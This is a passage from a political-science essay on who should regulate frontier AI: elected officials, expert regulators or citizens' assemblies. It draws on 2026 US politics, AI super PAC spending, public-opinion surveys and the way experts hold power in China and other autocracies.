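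Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, similarly found that prevention plans reduced the damage disasters did to municipal budgets, but that voters did not reward mayors for the plans.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust the government also put prevention first. Prevention stayed well ahead after respondents read arguments for both sides. The sample wasn't random, however, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to favour prevention. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's finding that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass about as often as other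 ballot measures.

Both results can be true, because a ballot measure asks voters directly about a flood barrier, while in a presidential election they may not know that the government built one. Legislators may also misjudge their constituents. They typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation for it, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

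The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If voters value prevention but never hear about it, publishing test results might be enough. If they hear about it and still don't reward it, there is more reason to take decisions about AI away from elected politicians. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent study for AI.

### The White House from June to September 2026

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Later that month, his administration placed restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that gave them much less choice. Both companies called the restrictions excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. The suspension ended after weeks of negotiation.

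Officials were alarmed by Mythos's ability to find security flaws, and the government acted before any disaster, in an election year, against the wishes of two of the country's most valuable companies. This doesn't fit the claim that politicians let dangerous products through to please voters or business. The critics have a stronger case about how the government acted. Without established rules, the administration could ask each developer for different changes and drop its demands whenever it liked. This gave it bargaining power that a regulator with a fixed test would have taken away.

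In mid-July, Claims Journal reported that the administration was considering an independent AI regulator, under a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Like FINRA, the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The plan broadly matched the one Hassabis had published earlier that week. The report cited unnamed sources, one of whom said Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was looking at it, and she usually takes up a policy debate only when it could hurt the president politically and involves many agencies.

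The plan stood to benefit both banks, which wanted less risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers, which wanted to know in advance what would get a model blocked. The White House might have gained too, because someone else would have received the complaints. Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians delegate risky policies for this reason. The White House also wouldn't have lost much control, since the president can probably now dismiss the SEC's commissioners, who would have supervised the new body.

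That same week the Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and AI shares fell. Officials sped up their work to give the industry more clarity. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar and still advised him, said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. This closely resembles the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because a competitor's release can suddenly make keeping a promise to hold back look like a disadvantage.

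The plan had produced nothing binding by the November election. In September, Trump told technology executives that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, "and I want to keep it that way" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

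Trump's refusal benefited developers that opposed binding rules. It also benefited Trump, who could still restrict a model or leave it alone, and could take credit for the industry's growth. But a wish to please voters doesn't explain his refusal well. In a Reuters poll published in October, most voters said that his administration and Congress weren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted new regulations. Trump also can't run for president again, which makes him closer to Maskin and Tirole's judge than to their politician.

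His argument about China might also be right. If American restraint only let a Chinese developer release an equally dangerous model first, an expert body acting in the public's interest might also decide against restraint. Unlike him, it would probably have to publish its reasons, and outsiders could check whether the Chinese model was as capable as officials said.

### Congress and the states

Congress passed no restrictions of its own, but its members argued about whether states should be allowed to pass theirs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure from a budget bill that would have pressed states not to enforce AI laws for up to ten years. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a milder version in a 269-page draft bill. It would set federal safety duties for large frontier developers and,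 for three years, override state laws that regulate how developers build models. These would include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake". His group had already begun advertising against the idea in Trahan's home state. Supporters of the draft could reply that a model built in California is used everywhere, so setting safety rules for it is naturally a job for the national government. They could add that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

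Developers would gain from one set of rules instead of many. Members of Congress would gain influence, and because the override would expire after three years, both sides would have to lobby them again. As long as the bill didn't pass, state politicians kept the decision and could claim credit for acting while Washington did not. These interests have little to do with whether the federal or the state rules are safer.

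Other members of Congress offered different plans, from federal technical standards to bank-style charters for AI companies. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Having many competing bills suits their sponsors, since each can show voters a plan without defending the compromises needed to pass one. Fiorina saw members of Congress take credit for vague laws, and a bill that never passes is even safer to take credit for. But most bills in Congress fail for ordinary reasons, so the number of bills doesn't prove that anyone wanted them to fail.

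### Campaign money

In 2026 two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, backed opposite sides on AI. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it is spent on elections.

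Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. On these figures, Public First, the network that wanted more regulation, outspent Leading the Future. But technology investors also gave heavily outside this contest. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the total contributions of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million. These totals probably include their gifts to Leading the Future, and not all the rest was about AI.

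The biggest contest was a June Democratic primary in New York, in which Alex Bores, the main author of the state's frontier AI law, ran for the US House. Sledge counts $21.3 million that the two networks spent for and against him, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. He lost, and many people took this as a warning to any politician who regulates AI. NDTV Profit gives slightly different figures, $15 million for him and $8 million against. If those are right, Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so it is hard to say that AI money alone defeated him.

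The victory also cost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman cancelled after OpenAI's employees objected. Both networks then mostly stayed out of close races. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided, while ten of Public First's 17 won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. A super PAC closely linked to it spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements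 for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor, who later supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

Money may matter more after the election, when few voters are watching. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents need only 41 senators to stop it. Those senators don't have to defend a position on AI in public, because they can object to a definition or ask for another hearing instead. An expert body created by statute would face the same kind of lobbying, but its opponents would have to pass a law to abolish it, and they would normally need 60 Senate votes to do so.

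### What voters decided in November

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era*, 2026). They took seven Senate seats from Republicans and will hold at least 54 of the 100 seats there, along with about 255 of the 435 seats in the House (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026).

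AI as an issue helped some candidates but probably didn't decide the election. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the outcome to high prices, the war with Iran and worries about corruption. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

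Those numbers are surprisingly high for a subject that few Americans used to name as the country's most important problem, but voters can call any number of things a major factor, and the poll combined AI with data centres. Data centres are visible, noisy and easy to blame for higher electricity bills. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, and Democrats campaigned against them in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere. A voter who dislikes a nearby data centre may have no opinion about whether outside experts should test whether a model gives help with pathogens.

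The new majority's plans show the same mixture. Chuck Schumer, who will probably lead the Senate, listed protection from rising energy costs among his priorities. Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants pre-release audits and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the FDA. His proposal is close to the expert body that critics of elected government want, and he won, though in a good year for Democrats.

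Passing any of this will be hard. Trump has said he will become "Mr. Veto", but added that "we'll probably make deals" at some point. If everyone votes and all Democrats agree, they need six Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans to override a veto. Democrats could attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that the president can't easily refuse. They can also hold hearings without anyone's permission. House Democrats had already asked five developers in October to report cases where their AI acted in ways its designers hadn't intended.

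Hearings could matter more than they seem to because they let voters learn about a danger before it causes harm, which in Maskin and Tirole's model is what makes elected officials behave well. But hearings also suit politicians who want attention, since a senator shouting at a chief executive gets on the news whether or not anybody learns what the company's tests found.

### Are worried voters producing regulation?

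Because voters are worried about AI, elections may push politicians to regulate it sooner or more strictly than experts would. The critics' case assumes the opposite, that elections make politicians too lenient. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending. Donalds's change of position and the super PACs' retreat from close races both suggest that he is at least partly right.

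State laws are the best evidence that elected politicians will act at all, but they fit both readings. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry opposed it, and asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Bores's bill in December 2025 after negotiating lower fines and a text closer to California's. Roll Call also lists a frontier safety law in Illinois.

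Legislators in California and New York passed their AI laws without waiting for a disaster, and before the sharpest rise in public concern, which came during 2026. Fear of voters therefore can't be the whole explanation. Conviction probably mattered, and so did the fact that one party controlled both states. But both governors weakened the bills their legislatures sent them, and neither law gives an expert body a veto over the release of a model, the power that would burden developers most.

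At the national level, the Republican Congress passed no restrictions in the two years when public concern was growing. If elections forced politicians to do what voters wanted on AI, Congress should have acted earlier. The better explanation is that most voters wanted regulation but few cared enough to change their vote over it, so politicians could safely follow their donors, their party's leader or their own views about China. Critics of elected government usually complain that politicians pander to an ignorant majority, but here the complaint would be that they ignored a majority that wanted more caution.

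An independent regulator might have served that majority better, but so might a president with different opinions, and the American record isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Nearly every political influence in 2026 pushed in the same direction. Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were, Trump was unpopular for other reasons, and both pro-regulation money and anti-industry feeling rose during the year. The result could be different in other countries. Most have no frontier developer to protect, few allow such large private spending on elections, and in a parliamentary system a government with a majority can usually pass what it promised.

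The June suspension also has no comparison case. If it prevented a serious cyberattack, officials were right to act without waiting for a procedure, but if the danger was as small as Anthropic and OpenAI thought, they interrupted useful work needlessly. Determining which is true would require the test evidence officials had and a prediction of what would have happened if the models had stayed online.

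The next two years should provide more evidence of what voters reward. National Law Review expects bills on children's online safety and computer chip exports to have the best chances, because both parties support them. A bill requiring independent testing of frontier models would be a better check on Healy and Malhotra's finding, because the benefits of testing come mostly from preventing disasters. If Congress adopts it only after an attack has hurt people, that will look like the pattern they found with floods. If it passes without an attack, and members who voted for it campaign on it and win, the evidence will favor Gilens and colleagues.

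## What the public thinks of expert rule

Most American voters wanted more regulation of AI in 2026, but that does not show whether they wanted it from Congress, a president or a panel of scientists. Pollsters have asked about government by experts for decades, usually without mentioning any particular technology, and the answers depend heavily on the question.

Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports the widest survey. In spring 2023, Pew asked people in 24 countries (30,861 people, according to Daily Journal) whether having experts, not elected officials, decide what is best for the country would be a good way to govern. Across those countries, a median of 58 per cent said it would. About eight in ten favoured it in Hungary and India, and about four in ten in Brazil, France and Israel. Support had risen in most countries since 2017.

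The pandemic may explain some of the rise. Among Americans who thought public health officials had handled it well, 59 per cent favoured expert rule, compared with 35 per cent of those who thought the officials had done badly. But people who already liked expert rule may have judged the officials more kindly.

The 58 per cent is less impressive beside other answers in the same survey. Median approval was 77 per cent for government by elected representatives and 70 per cent for citizens voting directly on major issues. Respondents rated each system separately, so they could approve of incompatible ones. In a country with exactly the median figures, at least 35 per cent of people would have approved of both rule by elected representatives and rule by experts instead. Respondents didn't approve of every system, though. Median approval was only 26 per cent for a strong leader free of parliament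 and courts, and 15 per cent for military rule.

### Wanting less politics

The political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that Americans do not want a bigger part in political decisions. Their evidence, according to the Wilson Center, was a Gallup survey from spring 1998 and eight focus groups. One participant said she no longer went to city council meetings because *Wheel of Fortune* was on.

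*The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) reports that 86 per cent of respondents wanted elected officials to stop talking and take action. Nearly a third thought government would run better if non-elected, independent experts made the decisions "rather than politicians or the people", and a similar share thought it would run better if successful business people did. Nearly half agreed with at least one of these two views.

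She thinks people like these options because they overestimate how much everyone agrees. In the survey, 80 per cent believed Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5 per cent named crime, the most common answer. Somebody who thinks everyone has the same goals will see governing as a management job and suspect that politicians who argue about it are serving special interests. People can make the same mistake about AI. Nearly everybody wants it to be safe, so a decision about releasing a model can look purely technical to people who haven't considered who gains from the release and who bears the risk.

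Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, doubted that people wanted to be left alone. They repeated the earlier statements in a 2006 survey and added a reversed version of each. When they offered "neither agree nor disagree" as an answer, 66 per cent agreed that officials should stop talking and act. But 92 per cent agreed that officials should debate thoroughly before major changes, so at least 58 per cent agreed with both. The reversed statements as a group drew very high agreement, and one was that the people and their elected representatives should have the final say "rather than leaving it up to unelected experts".

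People's answers predicted other things about them, which wouldn't have happened if they were answering at random. Neblo and colleagues conclude that many people would settle for experts as an escape from corrupt politicians, but would prefer representatives who listened to them. In a separate survey of 404 people, 62 per cent said they would be more interested in politics if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and less interested if those groups had more. Only 8 per cent showed the opposite pattern, which *Stealth Democracy* predicts.

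Two of the original researchers have since changed their account. In *Who Do the People Want to Govern?*, Hibbing, Theiss-Morse and colleagues (2021) call the four standard survey statements inadequate and propose more than 50 new ones. They argue that people want elites to make the important decisions, but only after those elites have come to deeply understand ordinary people's problems. If they are right, a panel of only computer scientists might disappoint the public even if its tests were excellent.

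Committed supporters of technocracy seem to be a small group. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2020) classified citizens as technocratic if they believed in expertise, disliked party politics and thought an elite should govern. About 12 per cent of people in nine European countries fitted this profile, rising to between 13 and 20 per cent in southern and eastern Europe. Technocratic citizens were better educated and more trusting than populist citizens, and they avoided the political extremes. Populist citizens also wanted more expertise in government but rejected the elite, so they might welcome an AI regulator's test results and still resent its orders.

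### A decision people dislike

General questions about experts leave out the possibility that the experts will decide against the person answering. Scott Rasmussen's *61% Say Follow the People; 19% Say Follow the Government Experts* reports a poll that included it, by asking what the government should do if "government experts and intellectuals" recommended a policy that voters strongly opposed. Sixty-one per cent would follow the public and 19 per cent the experts. Even among people with postgraduate degrees, 43 per cent would follow the public and 33 per cent the experts.

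The sample was 1,200 registered voters, and the wording probably reduced support for the experts. Scott Rasmussen has written of his "great faith in the commonsense wisdom" of Americans, and "intellectuals" is rarely a compliment in American politics. The question also assumes that voters have made up their minds, but they seldom have a settled opinion about a technical rule. Still, an AI regulator would face roughly this situation if it blocked a model that millions of people were waiting for.

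In December 2025 YouGov found that 61 per cent of Americans agreed that the people, not experts or elites, should make most political decisions. In the same poll 56 per cent agreed that ordinary people lack the information to make good decisions on many policies, so at least 17 per cent held both views. Their views may be consistent, since someone can think that voters should make most decisions but not those about pathogen tests.

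The parties were further apart on whether common sense matters more than expert analysis in deciding what government should do. Seventy-eight per cent of Republicans agreed that it does, as did 55 per cent of Democrats. Even an expert body with balanced party membership might therefore look partisan to many Republicans.

### Who should control AI

Most Americans have little confidence in either the government or companies to handle AI well. In a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, published in April 2025, 62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. The shares with little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly were 59 and 55 per cent.

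In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed about 3,100 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security. Seventy-two per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release. About half wanted the government to do so and fewer still chose the companies, though respondents could name more than one. But the question covered only who should run the tests. Someone who wants scientists to examine a model may still want an elected official to decide what happens if it fails, and the rival plans for an AI regulator disagree about who should make that decision.

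People elsewhere are somewhat more willing to trust their governments. In 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. All four are political authorities, so the results don't show how much people would trust a body of scientists by comparison.

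Campaign groups have commissioned polls that show larger majorities for strict rules. In January 2025 a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI found 87 per cent in favour of a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

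Both groups wanted high numbers, and it is easy to favour proof of safety when the question mentions no drawbacks. The answers also don't show whose judgement of the proof people would accept. All these surveys were done before the American government's restrictions of June 2026, and opinions about who should have that power may have changed since.

### Accepting a decision after losing

A better test is an experiment that gives people a decision they dislike and varies how it was made. Tom Tyler and colleagues found in 1985 that people in an Illinois traffic and misdemeanour court were more willing to accept the judge's decision, even when they lost, if they felt they had been able to put their case. Theiss-Morse objects that a judge has no stake in a parking case, whereas people think politicians usually have a stake in what they decide.

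She and Hibbing therefore ran an experiment with a self-interested decision-maker. Participants who had told the decision-maker what they wanted were much more upset by the result than those who had no say. People apparently mind being heard and then overruled by someone who profits from the decision more than they mind not being heard. A developer that invited public comments on a model and then released it anyway could expect the same anger, as could a regulator that people believed was working for the industry.

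That experiment varied whether people had a say but not the kind of decision-maker, so it can't show whether people accept decisions more readily from experts than from politicians. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported in 2019 that, across several experiments, getting the outcome they wanted affected people's acceptance far more than how the decision was made. If that holds for AI, a regulator's popularity will depend mostly on which models it blocks. To find out whether it matters who decides, researchers could describe the same model to everyone, vary whether a president, an expert panel or a randomly chosen group of citizens blocks it, and ask the people who had wanted it released whether they would accept the decision.

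### Choosing citizens by lot

Members of a citizens' assembly are also unelected, but they are chosen by lottery (sortition). Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen people or households. They then draw members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from specialists and campaigners, question them, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

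The appeal of having a sample of citizens deliberate, according to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, is that a good sample should show what the whole population would think if everyone could consider the issue under similarly good conditions. An opinion poll shows only what people think now. Whether the sample is good depends partly on who agrees to come. When Neblo and colleagues invited random samples of citizens to an online discussion with their own member of Congress, 65 per cent agreed in principle, and 34 per cent of those who then received a date turned up. That works out at about 22 per cent of the people approached, for a one-hour session. An assembly that takes up several weekends attracts a much smaller share.

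Ireland has the best-known examples of citizens' assemblies. A convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair met from 2012 to 2014, and 79 per cent of its members supported same-sex marriage. In a referendum in May 2015, 62 per cent of voters agreed. A later assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, and 64 per cent voted to allow it for any reason. In 2018, voters repealed the constitutional ban, with 66 per cent in favour. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, cite these cases as proof that such assemblies can lead to constitutional change.

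The assemblies helped put both questions on the ballot, but it is much harder to say how many votes they changed, because Irish opinion had been growing more liberal for years. On the day Ireland approved same-sex marriage, 73 per cent of voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which the same convention had narrowly supported. In 2024 about 68 per cent of voters rejected an amendment on family, and about 74 per cent rejected one on care. Both amendments originated in another citizens' assembly, although the government had changed its wording. Because the assemblies could only recommend, the public had a chance to disagree with them.

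Deliberations on AI have had even less power. In 2023 Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The company merged duplicates, altered the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic methods, and Meta held a forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people in four countries. All three companies kept the final decision. Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen citizens in 2024 to discuss the EU's approach to AI, and they too could only make recommendations.

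*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades such exercises by how much power the organisers give up. The third column applies this scale to a limit on how much a model may help someone make a pathogen.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | What it would mean for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The regulator sets the limit alone |
| L1 | It informs the decision | Citizens recommend a limit and the regulator interprets it |
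| L2 | It specifies the decision | The citizens' limit applies unless the regulator amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | It binds | The citizens' limit applies and the regulator has no veto |
| L4 | It starts automatically | A new type of model triggers a fresh, binding process |
| L5 | It governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

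Anthropic's exercise informed the company's decisions, which puts it at about L1. A higher level isn't automatically better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, making their decision binding only commits everyone to a mistake. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, and Ovadya works for a foundation that promotes these methods, so they have some interest in companies adopting the methods.

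### Citizens set the limit and experts measure

Landemore and her co-authors were responding to a hearing in Congress at which Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus both called for an AI agency like the FDA. They accept that agencies may be part of the solution, but they want a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and local assemblies to work out specific policies. This approach could be combined with an expert regulator, with citizens instead of politicians setting the acceptable level of risk and experts measuring the risk.

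Suppose an assembly of 99 people spends six months hearing from biologists, hospital managers, patients and developers, then recommends the pathogen limit described earlier, a doubling of untrained people's success. The legislature writes that limit into law, and an expert body runs the trials. Citizens can judge how much danger to accept without knowing how to design a trial, and the experts don't have to make that judgment for them. This arrangement is also fairly close to what Hibbing and colleagues think people want, since the experts would start from a statement of what ordinary people care about.

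A limit is harder to apply when the measurements are uncertain. If the trial suggests that a model multiplies success by somewhere between 1.6 and 2.6, the model could be above or below a limit of two, and the experts still have to decide how cautious to be. The assembly could prevent this by also deciding when a model can be released despite the uncertainty. For example, it might require testers to be 90 per cent sure that a model is below the limit before anyone releases it.

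A limit set when there is no emergency may also look wrong during an epidemic, and the assembly would be unlikely to reconvene in time to change it. Regular reviews would help, but by reopening the limit they would also make it easier for a developer to lobby against it.

Chance can change an assembly's recommendation. If 45 per cent of the public would favour a strict limit after careful thought, a perfectly random group of 99 would still contain a majority for it about one time in six. That risk is tolerable if the legislature can reject the recommendation, but much less so if the recommendation is binding. Running two assemblies separately would show whether the result depended on who was selected.

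Whoever briefs the assembly also has a good deal of influence over it, a danger Dahl saw in his own proposal. If frontier developers supply most of the witnesses, the citizens may set a limit that the industry's current models already meet. Organisers could let opposing sides choose some of the witnesses, as in a trial, though the citizens would still have to judge between experts who disagree.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a more basic objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly with binding power requires everyone else to defer to people they didn't choose and can't dismiss, which is close to what people object to in rule by experts. The members may resemble the public when they arrive, but they are there to learn about the issue, and by the end they may hold views that most people don't share. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that even advocates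 don't expect the wider public to study an issue so thoroughly. Lafont's objection is strong against an assembly that makes law, but much weaker against one that advises an elected legislature and publishes its reasons.

### Popularity and justification

Surveys can show whether people regard an institution as legitimate, which has practical consequences. Politicians can more easily defund or abolish a regulator that most voters dislike, and developers have less to fear from defying it in public. But surveys don't settle whether the regulator has a right to give orders. Many white voters in the American South supported literacy tests, and their support did nothing to justify the tests. For Estlund, what matters is how good people's reasons for objecting are, which a count of objectors doesn't measure.

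Unpopularity doesn't settle the question either. A regulator that blocked a popular model might be correctly applying a limit that elected legislators had set, and most people might still want the decision overruled at the time.

Some philosophical arguments rest on claims that surveys could check. Brennan and Christiano, for example, disagree about how people with less say would see their own status. Researchers could ask people who live under a powerful expert regulator whether they feel it treats them as inferiors, and compare the answers of those who agree with its decisions and those who don't.

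## Autocratic states and an international authority

An autocrat who wanted experts to decide on AI could order it, and he faces no election that might tempt him to allow a popular but dangerous model. If elections make politicians careless, expert rule should work better without them. China is the obvious test case because it has leading AI developers and its ruling party claims to promote people on merit.

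### Does China promote on merit?

The Canadian political theorist Daniel Bell makes the best-known case for this system in *The China Model* (2015). He argues that voters neglect foreigners and future generations, who bear many of a policy's effects but have no vote. He describes China's alternative as democracy in the villages, experiments in the provinces and selection on merit at the top. Officials pass examinations and then spend decades governing larger and larger places while their superiors assess them.

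In 2012 Bell and the investor Eric Li described how the party's personnel department had filled one senior post. Candidates sat a written exam, and organisers hung the papers in a corridor so that anyone could check the marking. Interviews and an inquiry into the candidates' character followed. The winner then needed the votes of eight out of 12 ministers. Bell accepts that practice often falls short of this standard, and he worries about corruption and about how such a system can be justified to people who never chose it.

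*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, tested whether good results lead to promotion. The researchers collected biographies of members of the Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, and estimated who ranked above whom. They drew partly on the party's own lists, which give the committee's alternate members in order of the votes they received. They found no evidence, at any party congress since China's economic reforms began, that officials ranked higher for having produced fast growth. Ties to top leaders, education and collecting more revenue for the state did help officials rank higher.

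Other researchers have found that economic growth does affect promotion. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) reported that among 254 provincial leaders who served between 1979 and 1995, those with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found that economic performance mattered more for promotion at lower levels of government than at higher ones. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that growth helped provincial leaders mainly if they also had connections to top leaders.

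These results are compatible if the party picks capable people for junior posts and then promotes the ones whom a top leader trusts. That process does screen for competence, and many democracies have nothing like it. But the screening is weakest at the top, where somebody would have to decide whether to halt a national champion's AI model. It also selects for skill at producing growth, which is the wrong skill for overseeing AI. An official who hopes to be promoted for growth has a strong incentive to help the local AI company. The growth figures are also suspect, because officials whose careers depend on them help to compile them.

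The system has also changed since these researchers collected their data. When Bell was writing, China's president could serve only two terms, but the legislature abolished that limit in 2018. Li Qiang became premier in 2023 even though he had never been a vice-premier, which is the usual preparation, and had recently overseen a chaotic two-month lockdown of Shanghai. He had been Xi Jinping's chief aide in Zhejiang province in the 2000s.

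### Able advisers and loyal ones

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a ruler might choose this way in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a dictator needs an adviser, but an enemy may try to bribe the adviser to betray the dictator. A competent adviser is both useful and dangerous because he can tell when the dictator is weak enough for a plot to succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictator's adviser values keeping his post at 1, joining a successful plot at 3 and joining a failed one at −10. A plot succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the dictator is vulnerable, which is one time in five, and 2.5 per cent of the time otherwise. A mediocre adviser can't tell the two situations apart, so he has to go by the average chance of success, which is 20 per cent. Joining is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.4 to him, and he stays loyal. An able adviser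 waits until the dictator is vulnerable, when joining is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, more than keeping his post, so he betrays the dictator.

Hiring the able adviser therefore exposes the dictator to an 18 per cent chance of overthrow, which he will accept only if the adviser's skill protects him from something worse. Egorov and Sonin find that weak and vulnerable dictators give up the most competence. The connected provincial leaders in Jia and her colleagues' study fit this model, since a ruler can more safely promote able people if some tie keeps them loyal.

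A panel of AI testers commands no troops, so a ruler has less to fear from it than from a general. But if he relies on AI to watch his opponents or run his armed forces, its testers know when those systems don't work, which is close to the kind of knowledge that makes an able adviser dangerous to him.

Dictators sometimes protect experts whose work they need. In 1948 Stalin let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko destroy Soviet genetics. The following year officials planned a similar purge of physics but called it off. Stalin needed the physicists to build a bomb, and David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) relates a story that he told his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, to leave them in peace because "we can always shoot them later". An AI regulator would need the same protection while telling the ruler that he could not have something he wanted.

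### Central banks without elections

Delegating monetary policy to a legally independent central bank lowers inflation much less in autocracies than in democracies, according to Garriga and Rodriguez, and other research supports their estimate. Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks (2015) studied 78 countries from 1973 to 2008 and found that an independent central bank restrained the money supply where political institutions were democratic. They argue that an opposition and a free press make it politically risky for a government to interfere with the bank, whereas a dictator can interfere without anybody reporting it.

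J. Lawrence Broz reached a related conclusion in 2002. Autocrats who want to make a believable promise about inflation tend to fix their exchange rate, because anyone can see when they abandon the fixed rate. It is harder to see when a government interferes with its central bank, but democracies can rely on an independent one because journalists and political opponents watch for interference. If this carries over to AI, outsiders should put little trust in an autocrat's law creating an independent regulator, and more in a commitment they can check themselves.

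Autocrats can also have good reason to deny appointed experts independence. Bodea, Garriga and Higashijima (2019) found that regimes run by a dominant party were more likely to fall if their central banks were more independent, apparently because the banks limited the spending that kept supporters loyal.

Some experts nevertheless hold real power under autocrats. Elvira Nabiullina, who has run Russia's central bank since 2013, was able to raise its main interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024, despite complaints from the heads of large state companies, because Vladimir Putin supported her. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, the last in March 2021, two days after a large rise in interest rates. Inflation passed 80 per cent the following year. In both countries, the expert's power depended heavily on the ruler's opinion of them,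 although Turkey is a mixed case because it still holds competitive elections.

China doesn't claim to have an independent central bank. By law the People's Bank of China needs the cabinet's approval for its main decisions on interest rates and the exchange rate, and in 2023 the party set up its own commission above the financial regulators. Yet inflation has been low for most of the past 25 years. A competent autocracy can evidently get good results from experts who only advise, as long as its leaders share their goals.

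### Who decides on AI in China

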